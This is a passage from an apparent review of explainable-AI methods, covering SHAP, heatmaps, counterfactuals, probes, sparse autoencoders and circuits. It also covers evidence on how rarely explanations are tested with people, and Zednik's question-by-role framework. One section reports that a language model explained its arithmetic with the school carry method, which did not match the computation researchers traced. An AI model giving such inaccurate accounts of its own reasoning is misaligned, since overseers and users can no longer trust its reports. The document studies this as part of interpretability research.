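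Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, which income and debt rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested assuming independence to simplify the computation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal fill-in by default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including one that draws values uniformly from a range and one that draws them only from cases with a specified model output.

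The marginal fill-in can run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. The conditional fill-in can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the marginal kind for finding changes that would alter a model's prediction and the conditional kind for scientific discovery.

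In every version, the scores divide up the gap between a starting value and the output. They don't predict how changing an input would change the output. An income score of 0.297 doesn't mean that a better-paid applicant with the same debts would have a risk 0.297 lower.

### Heatmaps by relevance propagation

A neural network's output can be traced back through its layers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a technique that does this for image classifiers. The technique needs the image, the network's weights and the activation of every unit.

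The user first picks a class, such as "the digit 2". The network's score for that class is the total relevance to be shared out. The technique divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to how much each contributed to the score, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and received an input of 2 from one unit and 1 from another. The first unit then gets 0.4 and the second 0.2. In general, unit j gets

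Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

where aⱼ is the unit's activation, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k already has. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the relevances in each layer add up to the original score. Some can be negative, which marks evidence against the class. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge, so a common variant adds a small constant to it.

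The output is a heatmap, a copy of the image in which colour shows each pixel's relevance, meaning how much of the score this rule traces back to that pixel. The viewer has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common. In an example that Zednik discusses, the highlighted pixels in an image of a handwritten 2 look like a 2, so a viewer can conclude that the network is responding to the digit. If they formed no recognisable shape, the heatmap would be just as valid but much less useful.

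Relevance propagation also has a built-in comparison. Lundberg and Lee describe it as equivalent to another technique, DeepLIFT, with the reference activation of every unit set to zero. Other heatmap techniques make the comparison explicit. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, gradually changes it into the real image, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image always scores zero, even if the blackness is what identifies the object.

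Researchers have since adapted relevance propagation to transformers, the networks behind language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this required new rules for multiplying activations together and for rescaling them to a standard size. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses such rules to score tokens, the pieces these models split their input into.

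### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, such as the same loan application with a higher income, for which the model would have produced a different output. It gives no scores. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the sceptics in the dispute over a "right to explanation", proposed this approach with Chris Russell in 2017.

The user supplies the model, the original input x and a desired output y′. The software then searches for an input x′ that makes

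λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises straying far from the original. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Suppose a refused applicant would get the loan with €4,000 more income or €7,000 less debt. If d measures distance in euros, the extra income is the smaller change. If d instead scales each change by how much that feature varies among applicants, and debts vary far more than incomes, the debt reduction may be smaller. Developers also have to rule out useless suggestions, such as being ten years younger.

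The only claim about the model is that it returns y′ when given x′, and anyone who can run the model can check this by entering x′. But the explanation doesn't show whether x′ is the only way to get the loan, or how the model reaches either result.

### Switching off the trees

LIME, SHAP, heatmaps and counterfactuals all explain a model's output in terms of its input, but an engineer who wants to repair a network usually has to know what its internal parts do. Two studies from 2017 and 2018 show how researchers began to find this out. The networks they examined are small and dated, but researchers still use the same reasoning.

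*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, then a leading way to produce realistic pictures. A generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network learns to tell these images from real photographs. One generator had learned to produce outdoor scenes with churches, often surrounded by trees. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether any of its units represented trees.

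The researchers first looked for a correlation between each unit's activity and the objects in the picture. In the layer they studied most closely, each of 512 units produces a coarse map of activity across the picture. They enlarged each map to the size of the finished image and marked the areas where activity exceeded a threshold. A separate model had labelled every pixel of the image as tree, building, sky and so on. To score how well a unit matched trees, for example, they divided the area that was both marked and labelled "tree" by the total area that was either. A perfect match would score 1, but real matches scored much lower. The unit they show for tables in a dining-room generator scored 0.34.

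A unit that is active wherever there are trees might still play no part in producing them. To test this, the researchers set a group of tree units to zero, changed nothing else, and generated the picture again from the same random numbers. The trees shrank or disappeared and the buildings remained. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the 20 most tree-specific units cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images, and the pictures still looked about as realistic. So these units help to produce trees, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained without them.

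In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, so the network had learned no alternative to them. When they instead forced on the units for doors, a door appeared on a building, in a size and style that matched it, but not in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently cancelled the signal where a door made no sense.

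The same approach was used to reduce visual artefacts in generated images. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that were most active in images with artefacts. Switching them off lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from these particular units and not from removing units in general.

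A feature detector is a unit or small group of units that responds to a recognisable feature and affects the output accordingly. Many units don't fit this description. When people described what activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator, at least half of the people agreed on a word for only 201 units. The pixel-labelling model also can't identify features it has no name for, such as the white bars at the top and bottom of the picture that one unit consistently responded to.

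### Two ways to do nested arithmetic

If a network spreads a piece of information over many units, inspecting the units one at a time may not reveal it. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from all the units together. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used probes, which it called diagnostic classifiers, to find out how a network did arithmetic.

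The network read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time and had to output the answer. It had only 15 hidden units, whose activations carried information from one symbol to the next. It did well even on longer expressions than those in its training data, so it had probably learned some general method. Hupkes and colleagues considered two possible methods.

In the *recursive* strategy, the network would work out each bracket separately: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. It would have to store the 5 until the end. In the *cumulative* strategy, it would keep a running total and flip plus and minus signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

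Both strategies give the same answer, so the output can't distinguish them, but their intermediate values differ. Zednik, retelling the study, notes that just after the network has read the 3, it must hold −1 under the recursive strategy and 6 under the cumulative one. The researchers recorded the value that each strategy would produce at every step of many expressions. They then trained one probe to predict the recursive values from the 15 activations and another to predict the cumulative ones.

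For expressions with nine numbers, the probe's readings correlated with the expected values at 0.52 for the recursive strategy and 0.95 for the cumulative one. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy would be adding or subtracting at a given moment, with an accuracy of 0.93 on these expressions.

This is good evidence against the fully recursive strategy, but the cumulative strategy didn't fit perfectly. The probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, such as 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)), which in theory should be no harder for the cumulative strategy. The probes' readings also drifted smoothly from step to step, whereas a running total should jump when a new number arrives and otherwise stay the same. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy, though they could only test strategies they had thought of beforehand.

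### Why a probe cannot show that the model uses what it finds

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as two parts, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into internal activations and g turns those activations into an output. A probe takes h(x) as input, so its accuracy depends on what information the activations contain and would be the same even if g ignored that information.

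The loan network's first layers might preserve an applicant's month of birth because it was part of the input and nothing in training removed it. A probe could then read the month almost perfectly, but if the later layers gave it no weight, changing the month would not change any applicant's score. Bau and colleagues make a similar point about their generator. When it draws a tree, its internal activity must contain the information that a tree is present, since the rest of the network draws the picture from that activity. They ask how the network encodes the tree and which units produce it.

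Hupkes and colleagues found a possible case in their own network. Two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would switch between adding and subtracting. One clearly influenced the final answer, while the other had almost no direct influence. The second could still have affected the answer indirectly, through its connections to later steps, so its activity alone doesn't show whether the network used it.

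Another problem is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Hupkes and colleagues used a simple linear probe for this reason. To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Bau and colleagues did. Zednik wrote in 2019 that probes had the disadvantage of offering no clear way to do this. Later methods partly fill the gap. In *amnesic probing*, researchers delete the information that a probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A technique called TCAV trains a linear probe to separate examples with and without a concept, such as stripes. It then measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations move in the direction the probe has learned.

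### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose what a probe looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features that people or other models then try to name. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the usual reason for using sparse autoencoders. A language model seems to represent more concepts than a layer has units, so several unrelated concepts share the same units, and a single unit's activity is ambiguous.

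The autoencoder takes in the activations of one layer, a list of numbers for each token. An *encoder* turns them into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. A *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original activations:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i for this token, dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features small. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, m ranges from 4,000 to 128,000.

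At this point the features have no names. Usually, a second language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Greek philosophers". Another model tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. This test can easily miss errors. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may mention neither, in which case it can't show whether the description is right.

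The output therefore combines the claim that these few directions nearly add up to the layer's activity with the claim that each direction stands for the concept in its label. Accurate rebuilding supports only the first claim. It is also unclear which model the explanation describes, because the rebuilding is never perfect. Kůr and colleagues point out that when researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to an output, the results apply to the network with the rebuilt activations inserted, whose output may differ from the original's.

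### Circuits, and internal analysis in 2025 and 2026

Features are the parts of an explanation, and a circuit adds an account of how they work together. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The induction head is a well-known example in language models. If a text has mentioned "Anna Kowalska" and "Anna" comes up again, the circuit makes "Kowalska" a likely next word. A component in an early layer records, at each position, which word came just before. A component in a later layer finds the position that follows the earlier "Anna" and copies the word at that position.

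To find a circuit, researchers typically choose a task and write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They run the model on both prompts, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Components that change the output go into the circuit. The researchers can then disable everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. Describing a circuit is a stronger claim than a probing result, since it covers both which parts the computation needs and what each one does.

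Much of this work was slow and manual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the study of single neurons, through a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, to sparse autoencoders that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic combined features and circuits. They replaced parts of a language model with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of the network instead of rebuilding its current activity. They could then graph how features influenced one another for a single prompt.

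One of these prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, it answered Sacramento. This test applies the logic of the tree experiment to a step of reasoning in a language model.

Barez and colleagues also cover newer techniques that train a language model to describe internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoders of this kind to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions can include things that no researcher thought to look for, but a fluent description can still be wrong, so it needs the same experimental checks as a label on a feature.

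### When a language model explains itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model receives the question along with the earlier conversation and generates a reply token by token, as it would for any other question. The reply may state the actual reasons for the earlier answer, but unlike MYCIN's WHY command, this procedure has no step that looks up what the program did. A reader may therefore not be able to tell a true account from a merely plausible one.

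Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. In the same 2025 work, Anthropic's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers did not find this method in the network. It is the method schools teach, and probably the one that most explanations of addition in the training data describe.

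## Many new techniques, few tests of whether they explain

Researchers invent techniques for explaining models much faster than they find out whether the techniques explain anything. Several teams have tried to measure this gap by counting what XAI papers contain.

### What the papers claim to do

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then selected the papers that were mainly about explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about them. The team dates the papers to 2023 and 2024, but the results also include ICLR 2025.

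According to the language model, 77% of the papers proposed a new technique, but only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. About 20% emphasised theory, though on closer inspection the theory usually dealt with side issues. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% reported a user study.

These figures are based on what the papers claimed, so a weak test of faithfulness counts as much as a careful one. They also include papers that are not about post hoc techniques, the main target of the team's criticism. By the language model's classification, about twice as many papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design as about post hoc techniques.

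To check the language model, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions, and their answers matched the model's on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the real rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly marked one in 20 papers without a user study as having one, those errors would account for four or five of the 11 percentage points. Counts made by human readers are therefore a useful comparison.

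### What human readers found

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an XAI technique at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. A quantitative measure was used in 58%, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies, about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant subject. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

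Reviews of narrower topics give similar figures. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites a 2021 review of contrastive explanations, which compare the actual output with an alternative. In that review, only 21% of the approaches had been tested on people.

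*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. This is almost certainly too low, because the team looked for human tests only in papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Their published search terms leave out "user study", the usual name for such a test, so they would have missed any paper that used only that phrase.

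| Count | What it covers | Share that tested explanations on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a technique, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| 2021 review cited in *The explanation dialogues* | Approaches to contrastive explanation | 21% |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 238 papers on trial-and-error learning | 23% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, main count | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
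| Moshkovitz and colleagues, smaller check | Papers from a computer-vision and a language conference, 2025 | 19% and 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers from about a decade | 0.7% |

Apart from the last row, the counts range from about one paper in ten to one in four. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so their count represents the machine-learning community better than XAI as a whole.

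Suh and colleagues found that nearly half of the 237 relevant papers that did use such phrases, 109, had not tested their explanations on people at all. Of the 128 that had, 13 didn't report the number of participants, and several relied on only two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. So a paper can include a user study without showing that anyone understood the model better.

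### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the most widely used classification of tests for explanations. It groups the tests by who takes part and what the participants do.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation has experts do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers see whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help.
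- *Human-grounded* evaluation usually has laypeople do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Software computes a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features the explanation mentions.

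*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports that functionally grounded evaluation still dominates. The main reasons are practical. A study with people takes time and money and often needs approval from an ethics board, while software can score a technique overnight. Small changes to a technique's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of participants could judge.

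Doshi-Velez and Kim accept computed scores when a technique is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Otherwise, they consider such scores most appropriate after tests on people have shown that the score tracks something useful. For example, a developer can reasonably aim for short explanations once an experiment shows that they help loan officers make better decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often skip such tests, and want them to treat the value of a property like brevity as a hypothesis to test for each task.

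Some researchers think the demand for user studies has gone too far. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that this demand makes advanced techniques for developers hard to publish. A bank's customers will never see the heatmap an engineer uses to find a fault, so their opinion of it is irrelevant. Nauta and colleagues also report a worry that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations. A technique that accurately shows a model doing something strange would then score poorly in user studies.

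These are good reasons not to ask laypeople whether they like an engineer's tool. But researchers can still test whether engineers find more faults when they use the tool than when they don't. Biecek and Samek would probably agree, since they think a technique is good if it brings a measurable benefit to the people it is for.

Freiesleben and König (2023) make a different objection in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* An experiment can show which of several explanations works best for a particular person, but it can't settle what counts as an explanation. Researchers could test an unlimited number of outputs, so they need some theory to decide which are worth trying. This is a reason to do conceptual work before a user study, but it doesn't justify papers that do neither.

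### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They set aside nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design, which left 34, of whom 24 were academics. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Twenty of the 34 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug or improve a model.

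When asked why they had picked a particular technique, 18 respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common choice, but the 24 respondents who used it named 16 different techniques.

Fifteen respondents (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5%) hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of these eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three weren't sure. Twelve respondents had used a quantitative measure, and four had run a user study.

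The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. But an odd explanation can come from a bad technique or a bad model, and the comparison doesn't show which. Suppose an image classifier identifies animals by relying on a watermark. A correct heatmap will highlight the watermark, and an expert who expects to see the animal highlighted may conclude that the heatmap is faulty. A technique that always highlights the animal would pass the check, and the fault in the classifier would go unnoticed.

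Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. The team warns that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Some of the reported benefits are probably real, since a heatmap can help an engineer find a fault and then confirm it by other means. But with only 34 respondents, mostly academics, the survey can't show how often this happens.

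### Algorithms before problems

Haufe and colleagues blame the lack of good tests on what they call "algorithm-first" development, in which researchers design an algorithm and then look for datasets and models on which it seems useful. Since the researchers choose which experiments to run and report, a success may be a coincidence. Starting with the algorithm also encourages the circularity seen in LIME, whose output has no separate definition of importance to be checked against.

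Benchmarks can be circular in a similar way. Freiesleben and König describe a typical paper that presents a technique with some mathematics and attractive pictures, then shows that it outperforms other techniques on a benchmark invented for the paper. They write that such benchmarks become "advertisement space". The other techniques often do worse because they were developed for a different purpose.

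Stefanowski finds this problem in research on counterfactual explanations. Developers often build these techniques to do well on a chosen measure, such as closeness to the original input, and then report good results on that measure. In the loan example, a program that measures distance in euros and one that scales each change can recommend different steps. Each program scores better by its own measure, but neither score shows which step the applicant would find easier.

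SHAP is a partial exception, because Lundberg and Lee derived its scores from conditions they stated openly. But Haufe and colleagues regard such conditions as useful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct or fit for its purpose.

Feature attribution techniques are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Mathematicians have sometimes had more success in turning a vague idea into a precise definition that everybody accepts. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the example of computability. In the 1930s several people defined it in very different ways, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is strong evidence that they had captured the same idea.

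Bordt and colleagues doubt that a better benchmark would solve this. Statisticians know what the mean and the median each measure, so they don't compare them on a collection of datasets to see which wins. They know, for example, that a few billionaires will raise a country's mean income but hardly affect the median. Standard benchmarks would still be better than a different one for every paper, since they can at least expose techniques that fail.

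### Did deep learning not start the same way?

One reply to this criticism is that methods often come before theory. Engineers built deep networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Perhaps XAI researchers should likewise keep inventing techniques, drop the ones that fail, and let a consensus emerge. Building theory around the current techniques could be a waste of time if many of them are broken.

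Moshkovitz and colleagues reject this view because deep learning had a clear measure of progress. Researchers could check whether a new image classifier made fewer errors on the test images, so they could tell which ideas to keep without knowing why they worked. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a reflection by one of the team, gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Computer-vision researchers agreed that doing better on it was progress, and XAI has nothing comparable.

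This reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "foundations first". Early deep learning had a good measure and managed without much theory. Where XAI has a good measure, the same approach can work. For example, when Bau and colleagues switched off the units behind visual artefacts, the generated images moved measurably closer to real ones. Biecek and Samek call for more techniques of this sort, which find and fix faults in models. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want to stop the development of techniques either, and they mainly criticise those that promise to help stakeholders.

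For techniques that make this promise, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests measuring how much an explanation improves a specified decision. It defines three quantities: the best result any decision-maker could achieve with the explanation, how much of that possible benefit people don't already get from their own judgement, and how much better or worse people actually do when they receive the explanation. Measuring the third requires an experiment.

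The first quantity could save researchers a lot of effort. If even an ideal loan officer would make no better decisions with the explanation than without it, there is no point in testing it on real ones. If the ideal officer would benefit but real officers don't, the problem is probably how the explanation is presented or used. However, researchers have to specify the decision first, and a technique that improves loan approvals may still be useless to the engineer who has to repair the model.

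## Which question an explanation must answer, and for whom

People can test an explanation only once they know what information it should give and to whom. For Zednik, this depends on the person's role. An explanation succeeds when it gives a person the "epistemically relevant elements" that the role requires, meaning the facts about the system that this person can use to account for its output. In the published abstract, Zednik adds that explanations should let people perform their roles. Since a teller, an applicant and an engineer need different facts, there are many black box problems, and solving one may leave the others unsolved.

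In a bank, common sense is almost enough to work out who needs which facts. Zednik looked for a general method in cognitive science, where researchers have always had to explain systems that nobody programmed, such as human vision.

### Marr's levels and the four questions

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because a shopper should pay the same total whatever order the goods are rung up in. The register might add digit by digit and carry the tens, using either gears or a chip. These facts answer four questions about the register: what it does, why it does that, how it does it and what physical parts it uses. Zednik applies the same four questions to machine learning.

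The *computational* level covers two of these questions. The first is *what* the system does, and the answer describes a function f from its input states to its output states. In the loan system, f maps certain values for income, date of birth and address to a risk value of 0.794.

The second question is *why* the system does this, here meaning why its behaviour is appropriate to its environment. Outside the computer, a regularity, f′, connects people's actual incomes, ages and addresses with the risk of lending to them. Answering the why-question requires interpreting the system's variables as features of the world and showing that f corresponds to f′.

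The *algorithmic* level is about *how* the system gets from input to output, so an explanation lists the intermediate states s₁, s₂, … sₙ and the steps between them. If the loan model sorts applicants into a category like "foolhardy", that category is one of these states. The *implementational* level is about *where* this happens, which means identifying the physical components that hold the states and carry out the steps.

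Answering a how- or where-question means looking inside the system. Zednik thinks people can answer what- and why-questions by looking at the environment in which the system learned or now operates. This means that many people don't need the black box opened, which is surprising for a field that talks so much about opening it.

### Who asks which question

The table shows how Zednik matches questions to roles and techniques. Its last column extends this matching to two kinds of technique that became prominent after 2019.

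| Question | Level | Who mainly asks it | Techniques that can answer it, according to Zednik | Extension to newer techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Operators; creators planning a change | Heatmaps, LIME | |
| Why is this appropriate to its environment? | Computational | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects | Heatmaps and LIME, if people recognise the features | Sparse autoencoders, if a feature has a correct label and affects the output |
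| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | Creators, sometimes examiners | Feature detectors, probes | Sparse autoencoders for the states; circuits for the states and steps |
| Where does this happen? | Implementational | Creators, occasionally others | Feature detectors, on some special hardware | Neither |

Zednik offers an argument from ownership for not answering applicants' how-questions. Applicants own their personal data, but the company owns the internal structures and processes that handle the data. Not everyone will accept this, since an applicant may need to know about the processing to show that it was faulty.

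Where-questions can matter even if they seem pointless for models that run on ordinary computers. Some self-driving cars, for example, use neuromorphic chips, which are built like a neural network. After a fatal crash, investigators may have to recover what the car was processing from a system that no longer works, so they need to know which component held it. People whose data are stored in the cloud may also want to know which country the servers are in, because that can determine which privacy law applies.

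### The tanks and the weather

A famous story, which Zednik calls probably apocryphal, shows how much a what-answer and a why-answer can differ. An army trained a neural network to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. It quickly learned to classify the pictures correctly, but it did so by recognising the weather, because the photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud.

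Describing f is easy here. It labels sunny pictures "friendly" and cloudy ones "enemy", which is correct for every photograph in the collection. But two regularities in the collection fit these labels equally well. The look of a tank predicts its side in the war, and so does the sky. Only the first regularity also holds on a battlefield, where the network would label a friendly tank on a cloudy day "enemy". Testing the network on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the fault, because both regularities hold there.

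A heatmap would probably reveal it by highlighting the clouds instead of the tanks. Zednik lists several people who would want to see the heatmap: the officers who decide whether to fire, investigators at the International Criminal Court, and the crews of the friendly tanks. None of them would need to know anything about the network's units or weights.

The story also shows that a why-question can be ambiguous, because Zednik allows the environment to be either the one in which the system learned or the one in which people use it. In the photographs, clouds did go with enemy tanks, so the network's behaviour was appropriate to its learning environment and wrong only for the battlefield. Anyone who asks a why-question therefore has to say which environment they mean. A bank, for example, should ask about next year's applicants, even though its records cover only past ones.

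### What the techniques can and cannot answer

A heatmap answers a what-question in detail by showing which parts of the input matter most to the output. If a risk score looks far too high, a teller can check an entry the heatmap marks as important, such as the date of birth, for a formatting mistake before worrying about a misspelt surname. An engineer can find out whether the system could save memory by ignoring the edges of an image. Hackers can use the same information to design inputs that look normal to people but produce a completely different output.

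Heatmaps answer why-questions only if the highlighted parts together look like something people recognise, as they do for a handwritten 2. This is a serious limit for networks that rely on patterns without everyday names. Zednik suggests LIME as one fallback, but warns that its approximation may oversimplify or misrepresent the model.

For how-questions, Zednik's main example is the tree units that Bau and colleagues switched off. A feature detector must respond to a feature and influence the output, and no other part of the network can be similarly sensitive to that feature. If such units are few and each has its own place on a neuromorphic chip, finding them also answers a where-question. The technique fails when the network spreads feature detection over a whole layer, which decades of research on neural networks suggest is common. It also helps only if people can recognise the feature.

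Probes still work in such cases, but they can only check programs the researcher has already thought of. They also show only that the information is somewhere in the system, so they don't answer where-questions.

The newer techniques fit the scheme quite well. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidates for the intermediate states, and a circuit adds the steps between them. Researchers can apply Zednik's conditions for feature detectors to both. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of Greek philosophers" helps answer a how-question only if changing it changes what the model does. An autoencoder also removes some of the need to guess the network's program in advance. But neither technique answers a where-question in Zednik's sense, because "layer 12" is a place in the network's mathematics, and the same layer can run on different chips on different days.

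Zednik concludes that XAI is well equipped to answer the questions people are most likely to ask. For some systems, only experts may be able to follow the explanations, because the features involved have no everyday names. A court could then rely on an expert witness to protect the rights of people who can't understand the explanation.

### The right kind of answer can still be false

This optimism depends on the answers being true, and the framework has no general test for that. It helps catch mismatches, such as an applicant who gets a circuit diagram or an engineer who gets only a heatmap. But a program that just coloured in the ink of a handwritten digit would also give the right kind of answer to the right person, whatever network it was supposed to explain.

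Feature detectors are the exception, because they have to influence the output and researchers can test this by switching them off. Zednik sets no such condition for heatmaps. The warning about LIME sets no limit on how much misrepresentation is acceptable.

Zednik presents the framework as a way to evaluate whether techniques succeed in explaining, and a false answer isn't a success. The framework therefore has to include a way to check answers as well as sort questions, even if these can reasonably be seen as separate jobs and it is hard to check an answer before knowing the question.

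### One role, several questions

The match between roles and questions is also looser than the table suggests. Zednik mostly assigns examiners why-questions but later assigns them how-questions too. This makes sense because an examiner who suspects that a model uses addresses as a proxy for ethnic origin may have to trace what happens inside it.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, discuss a model built to predict whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing would recover consciousness within 12 months of a brain injury. The model is a linear function of only nine features, taken from brain scans and clinical details, and it was right for 88% of the patients in external test data. A physician might have to decide whether the hospital should use the model at all, and later how much weight to give its prediction for one patient whose family is considering withdrawing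 life support. The physician needs different information for each decision.

Nyrup and Robinson therefore define explainability relative to a purpose. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give the audience information that enables it to draw the inferences it needs for that purpose. Anyone who calls a system explainable should be able to say who the audience is, what it needs to achieve, which inferences that takes, what information would support them, and who will provide it. Theories like this are called pragmatic. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), a non-pragmatic theory requires the correct answer to a question, while a pragmatic one requires a good answer to give to a particular audience.

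The purpose need not be one that the audience already has. A lender may think applicants only need to know which factors counted, while a consumer group thinks they should be able to contest the decision. Nyrup and Robinson see this as a disagreement about what people *should* be able to do. Their definition keeps the two sides from treating the disagreement as technical, though it doesn't settle it.

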